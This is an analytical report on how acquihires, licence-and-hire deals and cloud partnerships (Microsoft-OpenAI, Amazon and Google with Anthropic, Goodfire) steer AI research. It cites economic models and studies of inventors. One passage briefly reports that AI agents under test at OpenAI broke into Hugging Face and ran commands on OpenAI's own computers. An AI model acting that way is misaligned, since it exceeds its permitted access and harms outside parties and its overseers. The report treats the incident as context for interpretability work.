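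Several laboratories and cloud companies can bid for a promising AI start-up, which in theory should strengthen its bargaining position and make innovation for buyout more likely than a kill zone. The kill zone argument is also weaker where customers can easily switch between models. The argument is more plausible for a new AI chip, because programmers may have to rewrite software for it and will hesitate if they expect a larger chip company to buy the chip's developer and drop the design.

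## Deals that move researchers

Researchers leave much of what they know unwritten, such as which experiments failed and which settings make a model train well. A company that wants this knowledge has to employ the people who have it. When they move, their old employer may survive but be unable to continue the research, and the researchers may start working on something else.

The simplest way for a company to get a start-up's researchers is to offer them jobs. Yet buyers often pay the start-up's investors too, by buying the company or paying for a licence. Two economic models explain why a buyer that wants only the staff might do this, and they have different implications for the research those staff do next.

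### Buying out the rival employer

Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke argue in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (2025) that the acquiring company pays the start-up's investors to remove the start-up as a competing employer. Monopsony is the power of a single buyer, here the only employer able to make full use of a researcher's skills.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth 100 to the start-up and 110 to a large company. She also values being at the start-up at 20, perhaps because she believes in its mission. The lowest wage that either company can pay is 40. (These numbers are invented.)

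If the large company tries to hire the researcher directly, the two companies bid against each other. The large company will pay up to 110. The start-up can match that by paying 90, because working there is worth another 20 to her, so she stays. If the large company buys the start-up instead, nobody bids against it. The investors accept 60, which is what they would earn by keeping her at the lowest wage, and the large company then pays her 40. It spends 100 in total on work worth 110, and she gets 40 instead of the 110 she would have got from the bidding.

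Let v_A be the value of a researcher's work to the acquirer, v_S its value to the start-up, and b the value she places on being at the start-up.

- Direct hiring moves her only if v_A > v_S + b.
- An acquihire moves her if v_A > v_S.

In the example, only the acquihire moves her, and it lowers the total value of her work and her satisfaction from 120 to 110.

The model doesn't include the choice of research topic, but it has an implication for that choice. If b reflects a researcher's attachment to a line of work, such as safety or an unfashionable architecture, a company that hires her directly must compensate her for giving it up or let her continue. A company that buys her employer doesn't have to do either, so her attachment no longer protects the research.

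Bar-Isaac and colleagues also consider an acquirer that can try to hire the researcher if the start-up's investors refuse to sell. Suppose her work is worth only 90 to the acquirer, and she has no attachment to the start-up. If the investors refuse, keeping her costs them 90 and leaves them a profit of 10, so they may sell for about 10. The acquirer then pays 50 in all for work worth 90, and the researcher ends up at a company where she is less productive.

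The argument assumes that few employers can use an employee's skills, which is doubtful for well-known AI researchers. It also assumes that employees have no say in the sale. Founders of AI start-ups usually negotiate the deal themselves and own shares, so the model probably describes their junior colleagues better. A licence-and-hire deal fits the model only if the remaining start-up agrees not to make counter-offers or has too little money to make them.

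### Hiring people to keep them from a competitor

*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) presents a model in which a company may buy a start-up for its staff, even at a loss, because it fears they would otherwise make a competitor stronger. The start-up operates in an unrelated market, so the company is not removing a product that competes with its own.

Suppose two competing companies each earn 100 and a start-up earns 20. One company finds the start-up first, but the start-up's staff would not fit in well there.

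| Outcome | First company earns | Second company earns | Start-up earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys the start-up | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| The first company buys it, with a poor fit | 110 | 95 | – |
| The second company buys it, with a good fit | 70 | 130 | – |

These earnings do not include the start-up's price of 20. Buying it leaves the first company with 90, a loss of 10. But if the second company gets the staff and they fit in well, the first company loses 30, so the purchase is worth making if the chance of a good fit there is at least one in three. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, because the staff would produce more if they stayed at the start-up, and perhaps more still at the competitor.

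A company that bought a technology it could not use well could license it to a competitor, and both would gain. It cannot license researchers in this way, because it does not own them.

Hoarding is most likely when a company finds a young, little-known team before its competitors do, and when a dominant company faces a challenger. It is less common if both companies already know about the start-up or if the founder can bargain for a high price, and it disappears when there are many competitors. It therefore explains the best-known AI deals poorly, since every large laboratory had heard of those teams, but it could explain purchases of small, little-noticed start-ups.

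The model also applies to investments. An investor who can block a sale to a competitor can keep the team away from that competitor without hiring anyone. Benkert and colleagues find that such investments waste less talent than full acquihires but happen more often.

In the simplest version of the monopsony model, staff move to projects worth more to the buyer than their old ones, so their work changes direction. Under talent hoarding, they move to jobs that suit them badly, so the main loss is in the amount of useful research. Hoarding should also increase hiring, and it should increase layoffs if downturns are likely or tend to hit both companies together.

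### How long inventors stay and what they produce

The most detailed data come from biotechnology. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2023) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. It compared inventors whose company had already been acquired with inventors whose company would be acquired later.

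In the five years after a purchase, inventors at the purchased companies were 13.5 percentage points less likely to stay and 6.3 points more likely to stop patenting altogether. Patent output weighted by citations fell by about 30% (the reported 35% is a difference in logarithms), and the number of patents fell by about 13%.

An inventor counts as having left after filing a last patent for either the buyer or the purchased company, so someone who stayed but moved to work that produces no patents would look like a departure. The sample includes only people who patented in the five years before their company's sale. They would probably patent less later even without a deal, while the comparison group had not yet reached that point, so the estimates may be too high. However, the two groups had not been diverging before the purchases.

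Inventors whose work was closest to the buyer's became less productive after the purchase, according to the regression results from Verginer and colleagues and the table of changes calculated from them. The researchers, however, write that these inventors became more productive.

| Patent classes the inventor shared with the buyer | Rise in share who had left | Fall in citation-weighted output of those who stayed |
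|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 25% |
| 1–3 | 10.8 points | 20% |
| 4 or more | 12.0 points | 37% |

Inventors whose work was closest to the buyer's were less likely to leave both before and after the purchase, but the purchase raised departures by a similar amount in every group. Among those who stayed, output fell most in the closest group. That group had started with the highest output, however, and still produced more than twice as much as the group with no shared classes.

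Inventors who had patented mainly for the purchased company, rather than for several employers, tended to stay after the acquisition. Their output fell more than that of other inventors who stayed, while similarly specialised inventors who left did better. Verginer and colleagues suggest that buyers struggle to judge and absorb knowledge specific to the company they bought. A start-up's most distinctive research may therefore suffer even if the people who understand it stay.

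Staff who join technology companies through acquisitions often leave within a few years. Ederer and colleagues found that 45% of start-up staff were still with the buyer after three years. This figure alone does not show how many of the other 55% would have left anyway, but Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a comparison by Ng and Stuart. Employees who joined a technology company through an acquisition stayed for 1.75 years, against 3.1 years for similar people hired directly. One explanation is that people who like working at start-ups are harder to hire directly and more likely to leave for another start-up later.

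Even when people stay, the buyer may split up their team. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite another study in which this happened to more than 20% of acquihired teams. For a research project that needs the same group for several years, this could matter as much as the departures.

### AI researchers who moved from universities to companies

Most evidence on AI researchers comes from job moves unrelated to acquisitions. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) used 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to reconstruct researchers' careers. Of about 60,700 researchers with a long enough record, 8% had moved from a university or other public institution to industry. More moved into industry than back, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook were among the main destinations.

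Researchers were more likely to move to companies if they had many citations or worked on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Comparing company papers with university papers would exaggerate how much a new employer changes a researcher's topic, because the people companies hired already worked on different things.

Jurowetzki and colleagues estimated the effect of moving by matching each researcher who moved with a similar one who stayed. Those who moved ranked about 5 percentile points higher in citations afterwards. When the model allowed the effect to change over time, it started at about 8 points and shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it would take roughly a decade to disappear. The early gain could come from better computing resources, more publicity or a company's skill at picking people whose work was about to become influential.

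Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not its topic, and Jurowetzki and colleagues left "potential thematic change" to future work. They propose comparing the text of researchers' papers before and after moving to industry, using similar researchers who stayed at universities as a comparison group. The same method could test whether acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals change what researchers study.

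Google may have discouraged a research topic in December 2020, when it dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which were becoming important to its business. The case shows that conflict over a topic can end a researcher's job, but it doesn't show how often companies influence topics or how many researchers choose safer topics to avoid such conflicts.

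### Five licence-and-hire deals

The best-known AI deals of this kind had different effects on the start-up's original work.

| Deal | Start-up's earlier work | What the moved staff did | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | A personal chatbot and the language models behind it | Consumer assistants, then Microsoft's own large models | Turned to AI for businesses |
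| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Models that operate ordinary software | Models that carry out tasks in a web browser | Concentrated on products using its existing models |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Chatbots that play characters, and the models behind them | Gemini, Google's main family of models | Kept the chatbots but gave up training large models from scratch |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | AI for warehouse robots | AI for Amazon's own robots | Continued to serve its customers |
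| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | An AI programming tool | Antigravity, another AI programming tool | Another start-up, Cognition, bought it and kept the product |

Inflection is the clearest case of a company's mission moving with its staff. The company set out to build a supportive personal assistant, Pi, on models it trained itself. Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which took over consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. In August 2025 the division began publicly testing a large language model it had trained itself. In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of Copilot and narrowed Suleyman's role to developing models. Inflection kept its name and models but appointed new managers and looked for business customers.

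Benkert and colleagues note that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. This makes sense for research direction because work on a consumer assistant continued at Microsoft, while an independent company stopped competing to build one. Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, so the deal may also have added a developer of large models within Microsoft and removed an independent one.

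Adept's line of research continued more directly. Its co-founder David Luan moved to Amazon with much of the team and led a laboratory in San Francisco. In March 2025 the laboratory released Nova Act, a model for using web browsers. Windsurf's leaders also kept building programming tools at Google, which released Antigravity in November 2025. Cognition kept Windsurf's product going, so the Google deal may have increased the number of teams working on such tools. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq, and Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive as part of its investment in that company.

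Covariant's founders joined Amazon to work on robots, but in December 2025 Amazon also put one of them, Pieter Abbeel, in charge of research on its most advanced general models. A study covering only the first year after the deal would miss this change.

The Character.AI deal moved researchers the furthest from their start-up's product. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google to found the company, and the deal brought them back with part of its research team. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported in June 2026 that Shazeer and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, were leaving for those two companies within the same week. Shazeer had been back at Google for about 22 months, close to the average stay that Ng and Stuart found.

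Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped trying to train ever-larger general models. The deals may have caused this by taking away the people who could train them. But training costs were rising quickly, and Adept said its original plan would have required much more fundraising. If the three companies were running out of ways to pay for new models, they might have stopped even without the deals, and their researchers might have left for different employers instead of moving together.

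These cases also do not clearly show that buyers were hoarding talent. Google hired Windsurf's leaders just after OpenAI's agreement to buy the company lapsed, which fits that explanation. But Google gave them closely related work and released a product within four months, which it would have had less reason to do if it had only wanted to keep them from OpenAI.

### Researchers who leave to found laboratories

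Researchers also leave large companies. Verginer and colleagues cite Kim's finding that acquisitions lead more of the acquired inventors to start companies. Researchers who were never part of an acquisition leave too, sometimes to pursue an approach their employer did not prioritize.

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, is trying to build superintelligence at his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. The company uses the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, which learned largely by trial and error. In September 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was worth $5 billion and had hired from Google DeepMind and the AI company InstaDeep. Making trial-and-error learning the main method sets its research direction apart from that of large laboratories, which mostly use such learning to improve models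 that have already learned from huge amounts of text.

Jeff Dean's departure from Google involves even more money. In August 2026 Dean, Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. By early December the company had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). It aims to automate the cycle of designing an experiment, running it and using the result to choose the next one. Dean wrote at the launch that it would start with machine learning research, and he hopes to extend the method to other sciences and engineering.

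Fortune (2026) reports that Dean sees more room outside a public company for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. This fits the theory that profit steers research, though a founder describing a new company has reason to stress what makes it different. *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, an article by Liu (2026) for the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes an event at Stanford University where Dean was asked what he could do now that he could not do at Google. He first mentioned focus, because everyone in a small company can work towards the same goal. He added that a small, well-funded team can now rent computing power that once only a company like Google could have.

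Discovery Loop's direction differs less clearly from Google's than Silver's does. Google also uses AI to speed up machine learning research, so the founders may be continuing similar work elsewhere. Their departure could even weaken that research at Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes a deleted post in which the former Google researcher Peter J. Liu wrote, "The Gemini leadership left", and noted that Shazeer had gone earlier.

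New laboratories can therefore restore some of the variety lost when large companies hire start-up teams, but not necessarily all of it. Few researchers can raise a billion dollars within months, and those who can are often famous for the methods that large companies already use. A researcher with an unusual idea and no such reputation may find it much harder to leave to start a laboratory. New laboratories may also lose staff to a later deal, as Character.AI did.

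Researchers who leave a company sometimes keep ties to it. When Dean and his co-founders left Google to start Discovery Loop, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google would be a founding investor, supply the new company's cloud computing and collaborate with it on a research framework for machine learning systems.

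## What partnership contracts require and allow

A contract can steer a laboratory's research even if the other party owns no part of the lab. The terms can make some experiments cheaper than others, or forbid one side from building a certain kind of system. Outsiders rarely see these terms. Cen and colleagues mapped the industry using public documents, which they warn leave out private deals.

The FTC has the legal power to demand such documents, and it used that power to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024 and on public information up to January 2025. To protect trade secrets, the staff often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without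 naming it. They describe the terms and list "areas to watch", which are effects the terms could have, but they did not test whether those effects had occurred.

### Computing power and spending commitments

In all three partnerships, a company invests in the laboratory, which promises to buy the company's cloud services. The staff collected these figures from public reports.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
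|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Commitment to buy cloud services | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

When a contract requires a laboratory to spend much of an investment on the investor's cloud services, that money returns to the investor. The laboratory can use the services to train models, answer customers' requests or store data, but not to pay salaries. This makes research that needs a lot of computing power cheaper relative to research that mostly needs people, such as mathematical work on safety. The effect is weaker if the laboratory has other funds to spend on salaries.

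The commitment also favours experiments that suit the partner's chips. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 a year on ten experiments that cost 10 each. Five run on the partner's chips, and five need chips that only another cloud offers. The partner then invests 80, which the laboratory must spend on the partner's cloud at half price, enough for 16 more experiments. (These numbers are invented.)

| Terms and choices | On the partner's chips | On other chips | Share on other chips |
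|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| The laboratory divides its own money as before | 21 | 5 | 19% |
| The laboratory spends all its own money elsewhere | 16 | 10 | 38% |
| The contract forbids other clouds | 26 | 0 | 0% |

In the third row, the laboratory runs twice as many experiments on other chips as before, but they make up a smaller share of its research. Only the exclusive contract reduces the number of these experiments.

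The FTC staff found that some partners received significantly larger discounts than certain publicly advertised ones. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some AI chips for customers who committed to three years. The staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated similar prices.

The partnerships also include plans to design chips together. At least one cloud company wanted to make sure that a major laboratory did not train its models only on a competitor's chips. Because chips favour some model designs over others, joint design can make the laboratory's existing kind of model cheaper to train and a different kind relatively more expensive.

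The staff list the cost of switching among the areas to watch. Software written for Amazon's chips doesn't work on Nvidia's, and vice versa. Changing clouds can also be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later.

### Access to models, methods and engineers

More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. At least one allowed employees of one company to work inside the other. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

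Such rights can discourage or aid the cloud company's own research. In one case, executives agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, so the partnership replaced internal research. Documents also describe a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model became competitive. In that case, the partner's knowledge made internal research cheaper.

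Sharing can reduce how much a laboratory gains from a discovery. One company in the study described a risk of cloud partners "cloning" their partners' research. A laboratory that expects this has less reason to invest in methods it must hand over and more reason to pursue work outside the agreement. The theory of directed technical change implies this effect, but the staff treat the sharing of sensitive information only as an area to watch.

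### Exclusivity and a say in decisions

In at least one partnership, the laboratory could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or offer customers a substantially better model directly than through that cloud. Under such a rule, a model that ran badly on the partner's systems would take longer to reach any customer, so unusual designs would be less attractive to build.

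Consultation rights are weaker. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the laboratory, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. The staff found that companies used these rights to different degrees. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, while Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

Contract terms can also limit researchers outside a partnership. Marciniak points out that a provider's terms of service can define which research its users may do. For example, a laboratory could let outsiders test a model's accuracy but not look for ways around its safeguards.

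The FTC staff also considered whether partnerships leave less computing power for everyone else. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing to train their models. Its statement is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that the partnerships caused it, since demand had risen everywhere. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious, saying in the agency's announcement that the report showed how such deals can make it hard to change suppliers, leave start-ups short of what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information.

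### How Microsoft came to fund OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory and first ran its research on Amazon's cloud. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which GeekWire examined, show how Microsoft replaced Amazon and what each side wanted. Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support his case, so they are a partial record.

Microsoft became OpenAI's main cloud supplier in 2016, but at that stage it had little influence over which projects the laboratory pursued. In 2017 OpenAI asked it for a huge amount of computing power to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft refused because of the cost, and OpenAI got the computing power from Google instead. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suggested joint work on AI that extends human abilities rather than beating people, but sensed little interest.

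In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and Kevin Scott, its technology chief, thought OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. Microsoft therefore chose a laboratory whose direction it already liked. Bill Gates had wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, so the money might otherwise have paid for an internal programme.

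OpenAI presented its deal with Microsoft as a way to protect its research. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its technology to Microsoft.

That protection did not last. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021, and by 2022 OpenAI's most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's investment. OpenAI hired more people to sell its products. This is the clearest evidence that a partner's money led the laboratory to focus more on commercial work. However, Murati was reporting what Altman told her, and he may have favoured the target anyway. In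 a 2021 email he told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. In its announcement, which the FTC staff quote, Microsoft said that Azure would power all of OpenAI's work "across research, products and API services". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) OpenAI could no longer take a rejected project to Google, as it had done in 2017.

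### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's 2019 deal with OpenAI covered only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built such a system, Microsoft would lose its rights to later models.

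The companies changed these terms several times.

| Agreement | When Microsoft's rights would end | Where OpenAI could run its work |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | When OpenAI's board declared AGI | Azure only |
| 2023 | As before, but AGI reportedly meant systems able to earn investors about $100 billion | Azure only |
| October 2025 | Models and products: 2032. Research methods: 2030, or earlier if a panel confirmed AGI | Any cloud, except that APIs stayed on Azure |
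| April 2026 | Models and products: 2032 | Any cloud, but products normally reach Azure first |

The original clause gave OpenAI a reason to aim for AGI, since success would free it from sharing later models. It also gave Microsoft a reason to develop powerful models of its own in case OpenAI succeeded, but another part of the agreement reportedly prevented Microsoft from doing so.

Accounts differ on the scope of that restriction. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the deal barred Microsoft from its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to "pursue" AGI. An unnamed source in Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*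 said the restriction ran through 2030.

None of these accounts quotes the clause, and they differ on how much it restricts. A ban on building AGI would leave Microsoft free to do most of the research leading to it, whereas a ban on AGI research could cover almost any work on general models. The cap on computing power is easier to interpret because it would stop Microsoft from training the largest models, whatever their purpose.

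The strongest confirmation comes from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint announcement of October 28, 2025: "Microsoft can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (OpenAI, 2025). The word "now" implies that Microsoft could not do so before. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, its models would still have to stay below set thresholds of computing power, though these were far above what the leading models of the time required.

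So the clearest known case of a contract restricting AI research restricted the investor, and the laboratory gained protection from a possible competitor.

### What Microsoft did next

Nine days after the announcement, Microsoft formed the MAI Superintelligence Team under Mustafa Suleyman, who had joined from Inflection. The team included researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the cap had been "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that under the old terms, Microsoft had developed smaller language models and systems for images and voice.

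The timing strongly suggests that the contract had held back some of this work. But Suleyman said that Microsoft had been trying to become self-sufficient in AI for about a year, and the company had begun publicly testing its own large language model two months before the new agreement. He expected the full change to take several years. Forming a team also does not show how much of Microsoft's research effort moved. Measuring that would require figures for staff and computing power before and after October 2025.

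The earlier restriction may have had less effect than its wording suggests, because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models and so had less reason to pay for its own. In November 2023 Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work itself. Both the rights and the restriction encouraged Microsoft to use OpenAI's research instead of duplicating it, and nobody has separated their effects.

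### New freedoms for OpenAI

The October 2025 agreement also loosened restrictions on OpenAI. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the end of Azure's exclusive position to January 2025. OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. Outside researchers can download such models and study how they work internally.

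Some remaining terms could affect what OpenAI built. It could now develop products with other companies, but any joint API had to run on Azure. Other joint products could run on any cloud. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Azure remained the exclusive host for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. This gave a partner such as Amazon a reason to prefer joint products that keep such a record.

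The April 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit.

Willison and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are probably right about the payments. But the announcement does not mention AGI, the rights to research methods or the thresholds on models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology, so it does not show whether any limit on Microsoft's research remains.

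### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

In 2023, Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, Google and Amazon. Google invested $550 million early that year and agreed in October to add up to $2 billion. Amazon made its first commitment in September 2023 and followed it with another $4 billion in November 2024. In return for Amazon's first investment, Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years.

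The most specific research term concerns chips. Amazon announced that Anthropic would train and run its future models on Trainium and Inferentia chips, which Amazon designs. Anthropic's engineers also help Amazon design later generations of Trainium. Amazon does not supply these chips to other companies' data centres, so software written for them ties Anthropic to Amazon's cloud. Google's own AI chips are likewise available only through its cloud.

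These commitments lead Anthropic's engineers to spend more time making models run well on particular hardware. This work is mostly capabilities research, although cheaper training and testing can also help safety researchers. Having two suppliers makes it easier for Anthropic to refuse a demand from either, but some of its engineers may have to make the same model work on two kinds of chip.

The main terms that FTC staff describe cover money, computing, access and information, and none sets a topic for safety research. Anthropic has continued such research since the investments. In November 2025 Goldman and Kahn reported that it had a team studying how to control a future superintelligence. That continued work is evidence against the strongest fear, that a cloud investor would end safety research. It does not show whether safety's share of Anthropic's research rose or fell, because the company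 also grew and expanded its commercial work.

### What the UK and EU authorities concluded

Competition authorities in Europe asked whether these partnerships amounted to mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says a company has "material influence" over another when it can affect the other's policy, and "de facto control" when it can in practice determine that policy.

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In September 2024 it closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal tests, so it did not decide how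 much influence Amazon has.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of the company. Even so, according to Marciniak, the Commission's 2024 analysis of generative AI lists partnerships and cloud services among potential sources of market power.

These decisions concern legal jurisdiction, so they do not show whether the partnerships affect research. A cloud company can make one kind of experiment much cheaper for a laboratory it does not control, and a company with material influence over a laboratory may never use that influence to change a research project.

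### Direction or independence

The main evidence that partners dictate research direction comes from OpenAI between 2019 and early 2025, when Microsoft was its only cloud supplier and OpenAI needed Microsoft's next investment. Microsoft could also block mergers, payments to investors and changes to OpenAI's legal structure, because it had contributed 85% of the relevant capital. Its informal influence went beyond these rights. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's Nadella and Scott rejected possible new directors by text message, although Microsoft had no seat on the board. GeekWire likens this to a "shadow veto".

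None of these powers covered the choice of research topics, but influence over money and directors can still affect research indirectly by favouring projects that earn revenue soon. The 2022 revenue target fits that description. However, OpenAI was already working on large language models when Microsoft invested, and Microsoft invested partly for that reason. A match between OpenAI's research and Microsoft's interests therefore doesn't by itself show that Microsoft steered the research.

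The opposing view is that laboratories keep their independence and use the money for work they would choose anyway. This view has become more convincing as OpenAI has added suppliers. OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services six days after the October 2025 agreement. Amazon has since made plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI plans to buy two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Directions on Microsoft. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single computing provider three years earlier and now had several.

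Having several cloud suppliers protects a laboratory best against demands that only one of them makes. If Microsoft refused to support an experiment today, OpenAI could again take it to another provider, as it did with Dota 2. But every cloud investor gains when a laboratory buys more computing power and sells more products that run on it, so they all favour large models and commercial applications over research that needs few chips and has no customers. Choosing among Microsoft, Amazon and Google does little to change that.

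## Safety and interpretability research after a deal

The known terms of the cloud partnerships do not specify topics for safety research, but some recent deals directly concern that research. Since 2025, AI laboratories and other companies have invested in, bought or brought in smaller firms that test AI models or study how the models work internally. A buyer that wants this research has little reason to end it, but may still change what the researchers study, whom they work for and how much they publish.

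### Goodfire

Goodfire is a start-up that builds interpretability tools. Between April 2025 and November 2026 it took an investment from Anthropic, discussed a sale to OpenAI, and then agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI.

According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called research into models' inner workings one of the best bets for making them understandable. Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on Ember, a platform meant to work with any developer's models.

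Goodfire's posts over the next ten months give little sign that Anthropic narrowed its topics. They describe partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine, and the recording of a trillion-parameter model's internal activity. Goodfire had studied a DNA model before Anthropic invested, so its interest in science was not new. A company blog is weak evidence, though, because the company chooses what to announce.

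In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and some also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers. While staff tried to understand why, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in that headline is about four times the $1.25 billion at which investors had valued Goodfire in February.

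The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable as they are, and estimated that about 90% of those in one open language model have one main function. The standard view is that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. A buyer that shared Cammarata's view might have moved Goodfire's staff away from sparse autoencoders, which some of them had helped to develop. It could also have let him test the idea on much larger models.

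The sale of Goodfire to OpenAI did not happen. Goodfire reportedly believed it could be more valuable without the sale, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). That could mean more useful to the field or worth more money. Either reading fits, because Goodfire's platform is meant to work with every developer's models, and a competitor of OpenAI might hesitate to show its unreleased models to an OpenAI subsidiary.

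On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would bring in researchers from four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire and three groups that test AI models: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's platform to study what happens inside OpenAI's models. Their main tasks are to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. This looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz.

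Goodfire was already studying a similar subject. In work that Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, described in September 2026, Goodfire used Ai2's openly published training process to predict, before a full training run, how a model's behaviour would change. It also traced a loss of safety to individual training examples and tested ways to reduce that loss. The OpenAI agreement therefore seems to change the models Goodfire studies and the audience for its work more than the topic. Outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the Ai2 study, but not a study of OpenAI's unreleased models.

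If OpenAI does more interpretability research in 2027, the agreement may not be the cause. The July incidents gave OpenAI a strong reason to study its models' behaviour, whether by hiring Goodfire or by expanding its own team. In terms of directed technical change, the incidents raised the expected return on safety research before any deal.

### Control over topics and publication

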